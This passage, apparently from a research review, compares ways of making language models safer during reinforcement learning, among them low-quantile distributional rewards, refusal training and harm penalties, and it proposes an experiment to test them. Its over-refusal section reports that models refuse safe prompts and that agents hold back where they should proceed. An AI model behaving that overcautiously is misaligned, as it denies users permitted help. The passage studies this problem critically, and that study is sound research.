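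Other studies confirm that the choice of prompts affects safety. Mu and colleagues found that showing the policy more safety-related prompts during reinforcement learning made it safer but slightly increased over-refusal. Changing the ratio of prompts it should refuse to prompts it should answer produced a clear trade-off between safety and over-refusal. Bianchi and colleagues found that wording also matters, as models trained to refuse harmful questions complied with harmful instructions more often than models trained to refuse harmful instructions.

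Harder prompts can't explain the ranking result, since the reward models in each comparison scored the same 187 pairs. But harder prompts could matter a lot when training a policy on a low quantile, because a low-quantile reward has little effect if the training prompts never elicit harmful responses.

### Whether the gains come from refusing too much

All these methods can reduce harm by making a model refuse more requests of every kind, including safe ones. XSTest checks for this with 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe prompts. Bianchi and colleagues used an early version with 50 safe prompts, and their model trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of them.

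XSTest is now too easy for leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of XSTest's safe prompts. They refused 6% to 33% of the 1,319 safe prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Some apparent refusals come from a provider's filter instead of the model. For Anthropic's Opus 5, the filter blocked 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts and the model refused another 6.2%. An experiment on training methods should therefore run the model without such filters.

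AI agents also tend to be too cautious. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) tests whether agents proceed with an action or hold back. They held back at 28.1% of the points where they should have proceeded, but proceeded at only 1.0% of the points where they should have held back.

No one appears to have published XSTest or OR-Bench results, which would measure unnecessary refusals, for a policy trained on a low quantile of predicted judgment. Helpfulness accuracy and RAD's HarmBench results don't measure these refusals, and safety classifiers can't detect them. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* points out that Llama Guard correctly labels an unnecessary refusal as safe.

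Developers may be able to correct some over-refusal after training. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) describes methods that do this without retraining, such as changing the prompt. Any comparison should apply the same correction to every model.

### The case for not needing harm labels

The best argument for optimizing the low quantile is that it requires no harm labels and no record of which criterion each judge used. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that developers could combine separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, but only if they know which criterion each comparison was based on. Sometimes this is impossible to know, for instance when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

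| Method | Judgments or labels needed | Must someone identify harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Low quantile | Ordinary comparisons in which some judges considered harm | No |
| Refusal training | Roughly 500 to 1,000 harmful requests with refusals | Yes |
| Rule-based rewards | Written rules, 518 labelled responses and 6,700 prompts selected automatically | Yes |
| Separate harm model | Comparisons known to be about harm | Yes |
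| More harmlessness data | More comparisons known to be about harm | Yes |
| S-shaped reward or cap | Ordinary comparisons | No |
| Harder prompts | A scorer that can find them | Not separately |

The argument for low-quantile optimization is strongest for harms that nobody thought to list. A nurse comparing two answers may reject one because it gives a dangerous dose, even if the developer's rules don't mention medicine. If enough other judges prefer that answer, the reward model could learn to predict a wide spread of judgments for it and for similar answers, while a harm penalty built from the rules would miss the dangerous dose.

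However, half of the labels in the 2023 experiment were about harm, although the reward model's training data didn't indicate which half. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a low quantile works without judgments about harm. If the comparisons had come from people who considered only helpfulness, there would have been little reason to expect the spread to reflect harm. Labels that identify the criterion are also cheap to create. The researchers got many of theirs from GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than those available now.

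Developers would still need some harm labels to choose a quantile and to check that the spread in judgments reflects harm rather than length or taste. The method would therefore save labeling work mainly on large collections of old comparisons, or where no one can sort disagreements by criterion. For new data, recording which question each judge answered takes almost no extra work.

### An experiment that would decide the matter

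A fair test would start every policy from the same model and give it the same number of updates on data from one collection of comparisons. The researchers would know which criterion lay behind each comparison but hide it from the methods that are supposed to work without it. They would then train policies on:

- the mean predicted by a distributional reward model;
- its 0.01-, 0.10- and 0.20-quantiles;
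- the mean minus a harm score learned from comparisons labelled by criterion;
- the mean, after fine-tuning on 500 to 1,000 refusals;
- the mean, with more harmlessness data added in steps while the helpfulness data stays fixed, as Meta did in one Llama 2 experiment;
- the mean, with more hard prompts;
- the mean passed through the S-shaped function;
- the mean minus 2.33 times a spread predicted from the response's length alone.

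The length-based penalty is a control that doesn't use the reward model's predictions of disagreement. If it reduced harm as much as the real low quantile, those predictions would have added nothing.

Each method has a setting that makes it more or less cautious, so comparing one version of each would be misleading. The researchers should train several versions of each and plot harmful answers against over-refusal on OR-Bench-Hard. They could compare methods at the same rate of over-refusal and a similar drift from the starting model. To measure harm, they should use jailbreaks that were not in training, including attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request. A separate model could judge all the answers, and several people should rate a sample without knowing which method produced it.

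The test needs to be larger than the 2023 one. Each policy would have to answer roughly 1,350 prompts for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 10% to 7%. With 187 prompts, the rate would have to fall to about 3% to give the same chance of detection. Each method would also need several training runs, since RAD's results varied a lot across three runs.

The comparison should leave one type of harm, such as bad medical advice, out of the refusals, the rules for choosing hard prompts and the labelled harm data. The ordinary data should still include comparisons by judges who noticed this harm. If the low quantile reduced bad medical advice and the harm penalty didn't, working without harm labels would be a practical advantage. If the harm penalty did better on the labelled harms and no worse on the omitted one, developers who can get labels would have little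 reason to use a low quantile. A tie with the S-shaped reward would suggest that restraining optimization was enough, and a tie with the hard-prompt version would suggest that the policy needed better training prompts.
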